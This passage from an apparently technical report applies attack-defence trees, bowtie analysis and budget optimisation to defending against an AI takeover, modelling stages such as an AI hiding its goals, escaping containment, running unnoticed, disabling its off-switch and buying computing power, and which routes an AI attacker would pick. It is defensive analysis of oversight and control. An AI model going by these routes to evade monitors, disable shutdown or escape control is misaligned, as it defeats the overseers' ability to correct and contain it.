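| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% | Access control 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

The paths' probabilities add up to a little over 12%. Each input has a range, and the ranges for preventive barriers typically lie between 30% and 80%. The study's Monte Carlo simulation drew a random value for every input from its range and recalculated the total, repeating this 1,000 times. The median probability of losing control was 12.8%, and 90% of the results were between 11.3% and 14.4%.

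The study also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale and concludes that damage would usually be limited even after a loss of control. The figure does not support this, because the formula multiplies severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the central estimates give about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that could happen together.

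The study moved one group of inputs at a time to the low and high ends of its ranges to see which mattered most. Changing the starting probabilities of all six threats had the largest effect, moving the total risk from 12.8% down to 8.2% or up to 17.9%. Among the barriers, alignment techniques had the largest effect, moving the total down to 11.5% or up to 14.1%, a relative change of about 10.5% in either direction. The relative change was 5–6% each for international governance and shutdown mechanisms, and about 4% for access control.

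This ranking omits computing controls, which protect against three of the six threats. Applying the same test to them with the study's figures changes the total by about 11.5%, which puts them above alignment techniques. Access control and shutdown mechanisms swap places if the analyst uses Fussell-Vesely importance instead, because perfect access control would remove about 20% of the risk and perfect shutdown mechanisms about 18%.

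A barrier can rank highly in the study's test because its range is wide or because it appears on several paths. The test resembles SAPHIRE's uncertainty importance measure, which is Birnbaum importance multiplied by the spread of the estimate. The test is a good guide to where better evidence would help, but it can't show which barrier removes the most risk for the money, because the study includes no costs.

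Adding up the paths puts the six threats under an OR gate and assumes that no two happen together. That assumption has little effect on the total, since treating the threats as independent would lower the central estimate only from 12.4% to 11.8%. The choice of an OR gate matters more, because a single plan might require an AI to hide its goals, gather resources and disable its off-switch, in which case blocking any one of these stages would stop the plan. In the study's diagram, no single barrier can stop all six threats. Perfect computing controls, monitoring and access control would together block all six paths, but testing one group of defences at a time would not reveal that combination.

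The threats also keep the same starting probabilities when the defences change. Suppose instead that one AI could choose among the first five. It would do best to attack the off-switch, where the probability that all the barriers fail is 15.6%. If the defender made the off-switch perfect, the AI could hide its goals instead, where that probability is 13.5%, so the defender would have lowered the AI's best chance of getting past the barriers by about two percentage points.

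### Why the interval is so narrow

The range of 11.3% to 14.4% seems remarkably precise for an event that has never happened. The study presents this precision as a sign of robustness under its assumptions, but much of it comes from drawing all 23 inputs on the left of the diagram independently. In a typical run, some values are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel.

The NRC manual explains the mistake with two identical pumps. One pump may fail without affecting the other, but an engineer who takes both failure rates from the same database will overestimate both or underestimate both. SAPHIRE therefore lets users put such parts in a "correlation class", so that each run uses the same value for all of them. Drawing the values separately usually makes the spread of results too small. It also makes the average too low when the system fails only if both pumps fail, because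 the average of the squared failure rate is higher than the square of the average rate.

In the bowtie study, alignment techniques appear on three paths with the same range, but the simulation draws a separate value for each path. In one run they might work well against an AI that improves itself and badly against one that hides its goals. Estimates for different barriers may also share errors, because many of them came from the same few reports and surveys. If all 23 inputs were too high or too low together, the study's ranges would give a 90% interval of about 6% to 24%. If the errors are only partly shared, the correct interval is somewhere between that and the published one.

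Even the wider interval depends on the ranges being right, and the evidence for some of them is thin. The study inferred its 50–70% failure range for containment from reports that, in informal experiments, a person playing an AI often talked a human guard into letting it out. According to the study's notes, the source gives no figure for that range. The study also assumes that barriers fail independently, which it says may understate the risk of common-cause failure, in which several defences fail together for one reason. Correlated estimates would not capture that risk, because two barriers can fail together even when the failure rate of each is known exactly.

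## Choosing defences under a fixed budget in attack-defence trees

Importance measures rank defences one at a time and leave out their prices. A defender with a fixed budget must choose a combination, and raising the budget by two units can change the whole list of purchases. Security researchers study this choice with attack-defence trees, which show the defender's countermeasures alongside the attacker's actions.

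### Adding countermeasures to the tree

In the attack-defence trees that Kordy, Mauw and colleagues introduced, a countermeasure can appear at any level. It blocks one action if it is on a leaf and a whole sub-goal if it is higher up. The attacker may be able to disable the countermeasure, and the defender may be able to protect it, so attacks and defences can alternate down several levels.

Kordy and Wideł give a small example in *How well can I secure my system?* Eve wants the password to Bob's Windows account. She can guess it, or steal the file of scrambled passwords from his computer and run a program that recovers them. Bob can defeat the program by choosing a very strong password. He can also protect the file by encrypting his disk, which he unlocks with either a second password or a key file kept on a separate disk. Eve can get round the encryption by watching him type the second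 password or by stealing the disk with the key file. Security training would teach Bob not to type passwords while someone is watching.

Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, connect an attack to its countermeasure with an inhibition gate. The gate is true if the attacker carries out the attack and the countermeasure is not working. The takeover tree needs nine countermeasures, one for each leaf, at the prices already given. If D1, D2 and D3 are the countermeasures to A1, A2 and A3, stage A becomes:

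A = (A1 and not D1) or (A2 and not D2) or (A3 and not D3)

Copae and colleagues assume that the defender moves first, and that the attacker then sees which defences are in place and picks the cheapest attack that still works. This is a simple game. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues showed in *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* how to convert attack-defence trees into games and back without changing the outcome.

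Each countermeasure in these trees either works or fails. *Attack Countermeasure Trees* (Roy, 2010) splits a countermeasure into detection and mitigation, and both must succeed to stop an attack. If detection works 80% of the time and mitigation 50%, the countermeasure stops 40% of attempts. Two such countermeasures, acting independently, would let through 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. *Attack countermeasure trees (ACT)* (Roy, Kim and Trivedi, 2012) develops the idea further.

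The companion paper *Scalable optimal countermeasure selection using implicit enumeration on attack countermeasure trees* (Roy, Kim and Trivedi, 2012) covers how to choose countermeasures when the defender cannot afford them all. It uses implicit enumeration, which searches the possible combinations but skips any group of them that cannot beat the best one found so far. This method can be used even if the analyst has no probabilities for the tree. *Fast and optimal countermeasure selection for attack defence trees* (Muller, Harpes and Muller, 2017) uses branch and bound, a related search method, to find the countermeasures with the best return on security investment.

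### The budget problem as an integer program

Tang's integer program finds the cheapest set of defences that stops every attack. A defender who cannot afford that set needs a different objective. Kordy and Wideł first list the attacks in the tree and, for each attack, the smallest sets of defences that would stop it. They then use an integer program to pick the best defences within the budget.

For the takeover tree, the list contains the 24 minimal attacks. As in Tang's program, each leaf has a variable, here called x, that is 1 if the defender blocks it. With a budget of M, the purchases must satisfy:

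4x(A1) + 3x(A2) + 2x(A3) + 6x(B1) + 5x(B2) + 2x(C1) + 3x(C2) + 4x(C3) + 6x(C4) ≤ M

Each attack also has a variable z, which is 1 if the attack still works. For {A3, B1, C2}, the condition is:

z ≥ 1 − x(A3) − x(B1) − x(C2)

This forces z to be 1 if the defender has blocked none of the three leaves. The program then makes a number T as large as possible, subject to one condition for each attack:

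T ≤ z × (cost of the attack) + (1 − z) × 576

The number 576 is the total cost of all 24 attacks, so an attack that no longer works never limits T. The attack {A3, B1, C2} limits T to 15 until the defender blocks it. T is therefore the cost of the cheapest attack left, or 576 if none are left.

Kordy and Wideł offer two other objectives, leaving as few attacks as possible and limiting the damage from the worst attack left. The objective affects which defences the defender should buy. With 7 units, a defender who wants to leave the fewest attacks should block A2, A3 and C1. This leaves 6 of the 24 attacks, and the cheapest costs the attacker 21. Blocking A3, C1 and C2 for the same money leaves 8 attacks, but the cheapest costs 24, so this is better against an attacker who can choose among the remaining attacks. The number of attacks also depends on how finely the analyst divides the routes,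 which doesn't affect how safe the defender is.

Bob's case shows the weakness of counting attacks. He has 50 minutes to learn about security and wants to stop as many attacks as he can. Learning to choose a strong enough password would take 60 minutes, encryption with a second password 20, encryption with a key file 30, and security training 25. The program selects the second password and the training, which take 45 minutes and stop all four attacks that involve stealing the file. Eve can still guess the password, because the tree has no countermeasure to guessing. If guessing was already her easiest attack, Bob has spent 45 minutes without making her task any harder.

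The size of a tree is a poor predictor of how long the calculation takes. In Kordy and Wideł's tests on random trees, one with 28 nodes and 8,191 attacks took the solver 19 minutes, while one with 500 nodes and 23 attacks took a fraction of a second. Another had 80 nodes and only three attacks, but listing those three took more than three hours.

### The best purchase at each budget

The results for different budgets form a Pareto front, which is the list of best trade-offs between the defender's spending and the cost of the cheapest attack left. A purchase belongs on the front if no other purchase does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The takeover tree has five such points:

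| Defender spends | Leaves to block | Cheapest attack left | Cost of that attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A3, B1, C2 | 15 |
| 2 | A3 | A2, B1, C2 | 18 |
| 5 | A2 and A3 | A1, B1, C2 | 21 |
| 7 | A3, C1 and C2 | A2, B1, C3 | 24 |
| 9 | A1, A2 and A3 | None | No attack left |

At 5 units, blocking C1 and C2, or A3 and C2, would do just as well. An eighth unit buys nothing.

With a budget of 7 units, the defender should split the money between stages A and C, but with 9 units it should spend everything on stage A. The attacker has to pay for all three stages, so adding 3 to its costs is worth the same at any stage, and the defender should look for the cheapest increase. Blocking A3 adds 3 for 2 units, and blocking C1 and C2 together adds 6 for 5 units. Blocking A2 as well as A3 adds another 3 for 3 more units, which is slightly worse value. Blocking B1 adds 3 for 6 units, so it never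 appears on the front.

The last open route in a stage is an exception. Blocking A1 achieves nothing while A2 or A3 is open, but once both are closed, spending 4 units on A1 stops all 24 attacks. Concentrating the whole budget on one stage therefore helps in this example only when it completes a blocking set. With a budget of 5 units, a defender who spends everything on stage A does no better than one who spreads the money, and with 7 units does worse.

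*Mitigating Security Risks through Attack Strategies Exploration* (Mediouni, Nouri and colleagues, 2018) reports similar jumps in a case where an attacker works through an organization's employees. With no defences, the cheapest attack was to trick employees, at an expected cost of about 96. Training them to recognize tricks raised the cost to about 238, because the attacker then turned to bribery. The organization could add two measures against bribery: more training and a threat to fire anyone who took part. Adding either one left the cost at 238, but adding both raised it to 967. Without the training against tricks, adding both bribery measures did not raise the cost.

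A defender who gets the money in instalments should be careful with the Pareto front, because the best set of defences for a small budget may not be part of the best set for a larger one. Suppose the defender has 7 units now and expects 2 more next year. If it blocks A3, C1 and C2 now, closing stage A next year will cost another 7 units, and it will have only 2. It would do better to block A2 and A3 for 5 units, save the other 2, and block A1 when the new money arrives. Until then, the cheapest attack would cost 21 instead of 24.

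### Computing the whole front

An analyst has to run Kordy and Wideł's program again for each budget. Copae and colleagues compute the whole front at once by working up from the leaves and keeping a short list of pairs at each node. The first number in a pair is what the defender spends, and the second is what the attacker must then spend. Leaf A3 has the pairs (0, 4) if the defender leaves it open and (2, ∞) if the defender blocks it.

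The attacker's costs combine at each gate as in any attack tree, while the defender's spending adds up at both kinds of gate. After each gate, the algorithm discards every pair that another pair beats. The three stages of the takeover tree end up with these lists:

| Stage | Defender's spending and attacker's cost |
|---|---|
| A | (0, 4), (2, 7), (5, 10), (9, ∞) |
| B | (0, 5), (6, 8), (11, ∞) |
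| C | (0, 6), (3, 9), (5, 12), (9, 15), (15, ∞) |

The root then has 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations to compare, and the five in the earlier table remain after the comparison. Checking every possible purchase would mean comparing 512 combinations.

The same method can include an attacker who disables a defence. Suppose the AI could switch off the countermeasure to A1 for 8 units. Blocking A1 would then raise the attacker's cost from 10 to 18 instead of ruling that route out. Spending 9 on stage A would leave an attack that costs 18 + 5 + 6 = 29, and the cheapest way to stop every attack would be to close stage B for 11. One weak countermeasure is therefore enough to change which stage the defender should close. An attacker disabling a defence is a realistic worry if it runs on computers that the defences are supposed to protect.

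A bottom-up calculation can count an action twice if several parts of the tree share it. For such trees, Copae and colleagues use a binary decision diagram that places all the defences before any of the attacks, since the attacker chooses after seeing the defences. In the version of the takeover tree where a single act of persuasion (P) serves stages A and C, the front is (0, 11), (3, 21), (5, 24), (8, 27) and (10, ∞). The first 3 units should go on blocking P, which nearly doubles the cost of the cheapest attack even though it closes neither stage. Every later point on the front also includes blocking P.

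On random trees of 300 to 325 nodes, the method that works up from the leaves took about a thousandth of a second, while the decision diagrams took about 1,000 seconds. Trying every combination sometimes took nearly 10,000 seconds on trees with fewer than 50 nodes. All three methods can take exponential time in the worst case, because every possible purchase can be on the front, as in a tree that Copae and colleagues constructed. The MaxSAT solver that Barrère and colleagues used is far faster, but it finds only the price of stopping every attack.

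Copae and colleagues also tried their methods on a tree about stealing money from a bank account, either at a cash machine or through online banking. Phishing can give the thief both the username and the password. They first modelled phishing as two separate actions, which makes the diagram a true tree, and then as one shared action, which makes it a graph.

| Version | Points on the front |
|---|---|
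| Tree, with phishing counted twice | (0, 90), (30, 150), (50, 165) |
| Graph, with phishing counted once | (0, 80), (20, 90), (50, 140) |

In the tree version, the thief starts at the cash machine. If the customer covers the keypad, which costs 30 units, the thief switches to online banking. If the bank also spends 20 units on checking transfers by text message, the thief returns to the cash machine and uses a camera to defeat the cover. In the graph version, phishing is the cheapest attack before any defence is bought, so the text-message check appears to be the better first purchase. An analyst who counted phishing twice would have bought the keypad cover first.

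At the end of each front, at least one attack remains unblocked. An earlier analysis of the same case assumed that the defender had unlimited money, so it gave only the last figure in each row.

No optimal purchase in the tree version includes a strong password, and Copae and colleagues conclude that the defender should avoid it. This is too strong as general advice, because strong passwords are poor value given the prices they assigned and the attacks they listed, either of which could be wrong.

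### Defences that have to survive a failure

Before these exact methods, researchers often used evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of possible purchases and repeatedly combine, alter and select them. In *Optimal Security Hardening Using Multi-objective Optimization on Attack Tree Models of Networks*, Dewri, Poolsappasit and colleagues (2007) studied a network of four machines with 19 possible security measures, which gives about half a million combinations. They looked for the best trade-offs between the cost of the measures and the damage an attacker could still do.

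They then asked what would happen if one measure failed. Every purchase on their original front, except buying nothing, would let the damage rise. An optimal purchase contains nothing superfluous, so it has no backup. When they required purchases to withstand any single failure, the algorithm found different ones:

| Cost of measures | Remaining damage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58.8 |
| 4 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 22.8 |
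| 12 | 13.5 |
| 21 | 10.5 |
| 26 | 0 |

The 8-unit purchase both patches and disables the same vulnerable program on the server that holds the data. Doing both would be wasteful if either measure were sure to work. Dewri and colleagues preferred the 12-unit purchase, which adds measures on two other machines.

The takeover tree has the same weakness. If the countermeasure to A3 fails after the defender has closed stage A, the cheapest attack costs 15 again, as it did with the unlisted way out. If the defender instead spends 7 on A3, C1 and C2, the cheapest attack still costs 18 after the worst single failure. To stop every attack even if any one countermeasure fails, the defender must close two stages. The cheapest pair is A and B, which costs 20 units.

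Mediouni and colleagues start with every defence switched on and repeatedly switch off the least useful one, as long as this lowers the attacker's cost by less than 5%. In a case about an industrial control system, this removed all four defences, because the attacker had a cheap route that none of them affected. But the method ignores the prices of defences. In the takeover tree, each of the nine defences looks useless at first because the other stages are still closed. Depending on how it breaks ties, the method could keep only the four defences of stage C, which cost 15, and remove the three that would have been enough and cost 9.

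### An arms race between two populations

Dewri, Ray and colleagues extended the four-machine study in *Optimal Security Hardening on Attack Tree Models of Networks* by letting the attacker evolve as well. They evolved populations of 100 defence plans and 100 attack plans against each other for 1,000 generations. In each generation, every plan faced the best opposing plan from the previous generation. A plan's score was its average result over its lifetime, and the algorithm regularly brought back recent winners so that both sides kept the ability to counter them.

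The defender did well at first, but its results fell steeply as the attackers improved. Each side then gained at the other's expense until both settled on stable plans at around generation 500. Dewri and colleagues then searched separately for the best reply to each generation's leading plan. As far as the search could tell, only the final pair of plans were best replies to each other, which makes them an equilibrium.

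The attackers in this model can pay to break through a defence, and they can profit from partial damage without reaching the root. Partial success matters less in a takeover tree, where an AI that completes two of the three stages has not taken over. The equilibrium also holds only for one fixed tree. Dewri and colleagues warn that any change in the network can upset the equilibrium, and they recommend giving some weight to how much a new plan changes the existing defences.

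### A budget for the power grid

In *Fortify Your Defenses*, Meyur, Purohit and Webb (2024) divided a security budget among seven areas, such as staff training and user account management. They used the MITRE ATT&CK database to generate 397 possible attack sequences against a substation controller and 364 against a smart inverter, both devices in the electricity grid. Their mixed-integer program chooses how much to spend on each area to minimize the number of sequences whose chance of success is above a chosen threshold.

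A defender who used money inefficiently was told to put most of the controller budget into access management, which includes accounts and passwords. A more skilled defender also spent on managing equipment and on defences such as firewalls. Meyur and colleagues found no steady trend as skill increased, which they attribute to the fact that one measure can belong to several areas.

The threshold may also be part of the reason. A weak defender can push sequences below the threshold only by concentrating on measures that affect many of them, whereas a strong defender has money left for the rest. But the program counts sequences, so it has the same drawback as Bob's plan. An attacker who can choose will use whichever sequence is still most likely to succeed, even if the defender has dealt with the other 396.

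### Where the prices come from

None of these studies uses measured prices for all its defences. Bob's minutes are illustrative, and Copae and colleagues made up the defender's costs in the bank example. Meyur and colleagues note that the ATT&CK database lists countermeasures without their costs or effectiveness. They therefore assumed that effectiveness rises with spending, with diminishing returns, and used the budget to represent staff time.

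Dewri and colleagues describe a more systematic way to produce the figures. The security manager scores each measure on installation, operation, downtime, compatibility problems and training, then weights the five scores by how much the organization cares about each. The numbers in their example still express only relative importance, though. They also use a defence's price to estimate how hard it is to break through, so a measure at half the price of the most expensive one is rated a quarter as hard to breach. This is convenient, but an expensive defence can be easy to get past.

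Changing a single figure can change the recommended purchase. If Bob's security training took 45 minutes instead of 25, the program's solution would be to skip it and learn both forms of encryption, which would stop three of the four attacks on the file instead of all four. When Dewri and colleagues combined cost and damage into one weighted score, every weight on damage from 35% to 100% gave the same purchase. The compromises in between appeared only at lower weights, so a manager who weighted the two equally would never have seen them. The full front avoids this problem because nobody has to choose the weights in advance.

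Suppose blocking A1 in the takeover tree turned out to cost 8 instead of 4. Closing stage A would then cost 13, and stage B, at 11, would become the cheapest to close. A defender with 9 units could no longer stop every attack and should go back to blocking A3, C1 and C2. The order of purchases also affects how much of the budget such a mistake wastes. A defender who had already blocked A2 and A3 could use 3 of its remaining 4 units to block C2, and the cheapest attack would cost 24, the most that 9 units can now achieve. A defender who had started with A1 would have 1 unit left and would have gained nothing from the other 8.

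Errors in the attacker's costs affect only part of the front. If running unnoticed inside the company (A2) cost the AI 4 instead of 7, blocking A3 alone would be useless, and the 7-unit purchase would leave an attack costing 21, a result the defender could have achieved for 5. Closing stage A would still cost 9, because that price depends only on the shape of the tree and the defender's prices. A developer can at least ask for quotes on its own defences, but it has little evidence for estimating what a route would cost an AI more capable than any it has tested.

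## Dividing a budget between required stages and alternative routes

In the budget examples so far, a defence either blocks a leaf completely or does nothing. But most defences, such as a second reviewer or a better monitor, only lower the attacker's chance of success. No amount of money closes a stage completely with defences like these, so finding the cheapest blocking set is not enough. The defender has to work out how much each extra unit of money lowers the probability of takeover, and whether that amount changes as it spends more on the same stage.

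### The width of a stage

Suppose that the attacker is certain to succeed at any unprotected leaf, and that spending x units of money on a leaf lowers the attacker's chance there to e^(−x). Each unit removes 63% of the remaining chance, so one unit lowers it to 37%, two to 14% and three to 5%. For now, assume that money works equally well at every leaf.

The attacker sees the defences and takes the easiest route through each stage. A stage is therefore only as safe as its least protected route, and the defender should divide the stage's money evenly among its routes. If a stage of width w gets y units, each route gets y/w, and the attacker's chance of passing the stage is e^(−y/w). If the outcomes at the three stages are independent, the chances multiply. With a, b and c as the amounts spent on stages A, B and C:

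probability of takeover = e^(−a/3) × e^(−b/2) × e^(−c/4)

An extra unit of budget multiplies this probability by 0.72 if the defender spends it on stage A, by 0.61 on stage B and by 0.78 on stage C. These factors stay the same however much the defender has already spent, so the defender does best by spending the whole budget on stage B, the narrowest stage.

Spending 6 units on stage B gives each of its two routes 3 and lowers the probability of takeover to e^(−3), or 5.0%. Spending the same amount on stage A would lower it only to e^(−2), or 13.5%. Spreading the 6 units evenly over all nine leaves also gives 13.5%, because the three stages average three routes each, the same number as stage A.

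### Returns that diminish faster

Under e^(−x), the first unit spent on a leaf lowers the attacker's chance of success there by 63 percentage points and the second by only 23, so even this curve has diminishing returns in the ordinary sense. But the chances at required stages multiply, so a unit's effect on the attacker's overall chance depends on the share of the leaf's remaining chance that it removes, which is 63% for every unit.

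Under a different curve, 1/(1+x), the share shrinks. The first unit removes half of the attacker's chance, the second a third of what is left, and the third a quarter. The probability of takeover becomes:

3/(3+a) × 2/(2+b) × 4/(4+c)

The defender wants the product (3+a)(2+b)(4+c) to be as large as possible. The budget fixes the sum of the three brackets, and numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. With 6 units the sum is 15, so each bracket should be 5, which means spending 2 on A, 3 on B and 1 on C. The probability of takeover is then 24/125, or 19.2%, compared with 25% if the defender spends all 6 units on B.

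| How the defender spends 6 units | Takeover under e^(−x) | Takeover under 1/(1+x) |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | 13.5% | 33.3% |
| All on B | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| All on C | 22.3% | 40.0% |
| Evenly over nine leaves | 13.5% | 21.6% |
| 2 on A, 3 on B, 1 on C | 8.9% | 19.2% |
| 2 on A, 4 on B | 6.9% | 20.0% |

A defender who doesn't know which curve is right could choose the last row, which is close to the best choice under either curve. If the two curves were equally likely, it would leave an average risk of 13.5%, compared with 15.0% for putting the whole budget on B.

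The size of the budget also matters under the second curve. The first unit still goes to the narrowest stage, and the others join in as the budget grows:

| Budget | Best spending on A, B and C | Probability of takeover | If everything went on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| 6 | 2, 3, 1 | 19.2% | 25.0% |
| 15 | 5, 6, 4 | 4.7% | 11.8% |
| 30 | 10, 11, 9 | 1.1% | 6.3% |

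The defender should concentrate the budget on one stage if each further unit of spending removes at least as large a share of the attacker's remaining chance of success as the one before. If the share shrinks, the defender should start with the stage that has the fewest alternative routes and spread out as the budget grows. Defences with growing returns favour concentrating even more strongly. One example is a monitoring system that is nearly useless until it covers almost every computer, and all-or-nothing defences are the extreme case.

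### Unit costs and uneven routes

Counting routes is enough only if they all cost the same to protect. Suppose one unit of protection at each leaf costs the same as blocking that leaf in the earlier table. Giving every route one unit of protection then costs 9 for A, 11 for B and 15 for C, the same as closing each stage. These totals replace the widths in the formula, so A becomes the best stage to defend even though B has fewer routes. Under e^(−x), spending a budget of 18 on A would leave a 13.5% chance of takeover, while spending it on B would leave a 19.5% chance.

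The attacker's initial chance of success may also differ between routes through a stage. In the example used for importance measures, the attacker's chance at stage A was 0.5 through A3, 0.4 through A2 and 0.2 through A1. The defender should spend only on A3 until the attacker's chance there has fallen to 0.4. If a unit of protection again costs one unit of money, this takes 0.22 units under e^(−x). It reduces the risk as much as blocking A3 completely would, because the attacker would still have a 0.4 chance through A2.

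The next 1.39 units should go equally to A3 and A2, until all three routes give the attacker a chance of 0.2. Stage A behaves like a stage with a width of three only after that. A stage's effective width at any moment is the number of routes that tie for easiest, so a wide stage with one very easy route can be an excellent place to spend first.

### Series and parallel systems

Reliability theorists have studied the same problem in terms of series and parallel systems. A series system works only if all its components work, so an attacker faces an OR gate and needs to break only one. A parallel system works as long as at least one component works, so an attacker faces an AND gate and has to break them all. The defence against takeover is a parallel system of three stages, because it holds if any one stage holds. Each stage is a series system of routes, because it holds only if the defences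 on all its routes hold.

*Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values* (Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani, 2005) combined this theory with game theory. In its model, the defender's spending lowers the chance that an attack on a component succeeds. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) reports its finding that the defender of a series system should equalize the expected damage from an attack on each component. This is the same levelling as between A3 and A2, except that components can also differ in value. A less valuable component may therefore deserve more money than a more valuable one if it is more likely to be attacked.

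Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, studied systems that combine required stages with alternative routes. They assumed that defensive spending raises the attacker's costs but leaves its chance of success unchanged. The attacker sees the defences, chooses the order of its attacks and continues until it succeeds or finds that it cannot. The defender tries to maximise the attacker's expected cost, hoping to make the attack unaffordable.

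For alternative routes, their answer is the levelling rule again. For required stages, it is more surprising: the defender should usually strengthen the strongest stage first. Suppose that attempting any stage costs the attacker 10, and that its chance of success is 0.5 at A, 0.2 at B and 0.8 at C. The attacker should try B first, because if it is going to fail it would rather find out before paying for the other two. It then pays for A only if it gets through B, and for C only if it gets through both:

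expected cost = 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 13

Raising the cost of B by one unit adds 1 to the attacker's expected cost, while the same increase adds only 0.2 at A and 0.1 at C. The defender should therefore spend on B until B costs the attacker 16, which raises the expected cost to 19. At that point the attacker would do just as well starting with A, so the defender should divide further money between A and B.

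This advice applies only if the attacker can choose the order of the stages. An AI, for example, would probably have to escape its developer's control before it could buy computing power. If the order is fixed as A, B, C, the attacker always pays for A, pays for B half the time and pays for C one time in ten, so the defender should spend the whole budget on A.

Raising the attacker's costs also does little if those costs barely affect the attacker. Azaiez and Bier say that some computer attacks cost the attacker almost nothing, and that for these it may be more plausible to model defensive spending as lowering the attack's chance of success. This might well apply to an AI that worked mostly through computers.

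Azaiez and Bier adapted their method for mixed systems from research on the cheapest order in which to test a machine's parts for faults. In *Sequential Testing of Series-Parallel Systems of Small Depth*, Boros and Unluyurt (1999) had already proved that the testing rule is optimal for two families of mixed systems but not in general. After Azaiez and Bier's paper appeared in a journal in 2007, Ünlüyurt and Boros (2009) showed in *A note on "optimal resource allocation for security in reliability systems"* that its testing results for mixed systems were wrong. The rules for purely series and purely parallel systems rest on separate, older theorems. An analyst should be wary of applying the mixed-system method to a tree in which AND and OR gates alternate several times.

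### When the attacker spends too

Hausken treats each component as a contest in which both sides spend. If the defender spends t and the attacker spends T, the attacker's chance of breaking the component is:

T^m / (t^m + T^m)

The number m is the intensity of the contest. If m is low, the side that spends more gains only a modest advantage, as with trenches and machine guns in the First World War. If m is high, that side takes nearly everything, as when tanks and aircraft let armies concentrate their firepower in the Second World War.

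With an intensity of 1 and an attacker who spends 1 unit at each leaf, the formula becomes 1/(1+t), the second curve above. A small change in how contests work can shift the advice from spreading the budget across stages to concentrating it on one. If the intensity rises to 2, putting all 6 units on stage B would leave a 10% chance of takeover, while spending 2, 3 and 1 on the three stages would leave 20%.

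Hausken also describes a second common formula, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' spending rather than the ratio. If the attacker's effort stays fixed, each unit the defender adds removes at least as large a share of the attacker's remaining chance of success as the previous unit did, so concentrating on the narrowest stage is best. Hausken calls the choice between the formulas an important empirical issue. He quotes the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who thought the ratio suited open battlefields with full information and the difference suited conflicts with refuges and imperfect information. An AI hiding from its developer sounds more like the second case, but this is only an analogy with warfare. Measurements of how real AI safeguards respond to spending would be far better evidence.

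In Hausken's full model, the attacker can also shift its effort between components. This gives the attacker an advantage in a series system, where it can choose which component to break, and gives the defender the same advantage in a parallel system, where the defender can choose which component to hold. In a takeover tree, the attacker chooses among the routes and the defender chooses among the stages.

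Hausken finds that, other things being equal, a defender prefers a series system of parallel subsystems to a parallel system of series subsystems. The takeover tree is of the second kind, which gives an attacker more combinations to choose from. An attacker that needs (a or b) and (c or d) has four minimal attacks, because it can combine either first step with either second step, while one that needs (a and c) or (b and d) has only two. A defender can therefore gain by making routes incompatible. For example, if sellers of computing power checked their customers' identities, an AI that had copied itself out might be unable to buy any, even though an AI working through its developer's accounts still could.

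### Why the narrowest cut is best

The stage-width rule has a more general form for attack graphs, in which the attacker moves through a network from a starting point to a target. In *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020) model the attacker's chance of success on each link as e^(−x), where x is the amount the defender spends on that link. The defender protects a single target, and the attacker takes the path with the best overall chance of success. They proved that it is optimal to divide the whole budget equally among the links of a minimum cut, which is a smallest possible set of links that includes at least one from every path to the target.

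The proof uses Menger's theorem, which states that if the smallest cut has N links, the network contains N paths that share no links. The takeover tree, redrawn as a network, has a smallest cut of two links, B1 and B2, and the paths A1–B1–C1 and A2–B2–C2 share no links. However the defender divides 6 units, at least one of these paths gets 3 or less, so the attacker always has a path with a chance of at least e^(−3). Putting 3 on B1 and 3 on B2 gives every path exactly 3 units, so no other division can do better.

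The minimum-cut result still holds if links start with different chances, as long as every complete path starts with the same overall chance. It also assumes that money works equally well on every link. Its most important assumption is that the curve is e^(−x). In the takeover tree, the result fails under 1/(1+x), where spending on all three stages is better. Much of the rest of the paper allows any curve on which each unit of spending removes no larger a share of the remaining chance than the one before, including both of these.

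A defender with a different curve can still calculate the best division. Abdallah and colleagues showed that, for every curve they allow, the defender's expected loss is a convex function of its spending. Every local minimum of a convex function is also its overall minimum, so standard optimization software can find the best division without trying every possibility.

### Why people spread their money

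Even when concentrating the budget is right, people may not do it. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. Abdallah and colleagues used a standard formula for this bias, in which a true chance of e^(−x) feels like e^(−x^α). An α of 1 means no bias, and lower values mean a stronger bias.

With an α of 0.5, a defender perceives the first 0.01 units spent on a link as 0.1 units, and 4 units on one link as only 2. Returns therefore seem to diminish faster than they do, so the defender wants to spend at least a little everywhere. Abdallah and colleagues proved that a biased defender will always move some money off the minimum cut if the network has another, larger cut that shares no links with it.

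In their example, every attack uses the same first and last links, and in between the attacker can choose either of two paths with two links each. An unbiased defender puts the whole budget on the first or last link. A defender with an α of 0.5 puts a third of the budget on each of those and divides the rest among the four middle links. With a budget of 6 units, this bias raises the attacker's true chance of success from 0.25% to 0.67%. In the takeover tree, the same defender would spend about 1.8, 2.8 and 1.4 units on stages A, B and C. The true probability of takeover would then be 9.6%, compared with 5.0% if the defender concentrated on B.

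In *MORSHED* (2020), Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues tested this on 145 students, who each divided 24 units among the links of a small network. The students played ten rounds on each of two networks and learned after every round whether the attack had succeeded. The instructions explained how spending affected the chance of a successful defence, and the students could win $7.50 on each network.

The first network had one critical link that every attack had to cross, and only 27% of the students put their whole budget on it. The students improved only slightly with practice. The second network had a link between two parallel paths that was not worth defending, even for someone with the probability bias, but only 29% left it undefended. The researchers concluded that people have a separate habit of putting a little money on every option.

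Security professionals may do no better. The researchers cite a review of 13 studies that compared students with professionals. Nine found no difference in behaviour, and only one found that professionals followed the theory more closely.

Spreading the money was a mistake in the experiment because the students had a complete map and knew what their money would do. A defender against AI takeover has an incomplete list of routes and uncertain returns, and either may be a good reason to spread its money. But the experiment suggests that a committee that prefers to "cover everything" may not have weighed those reasons.

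### Minimum cuts against other rankings

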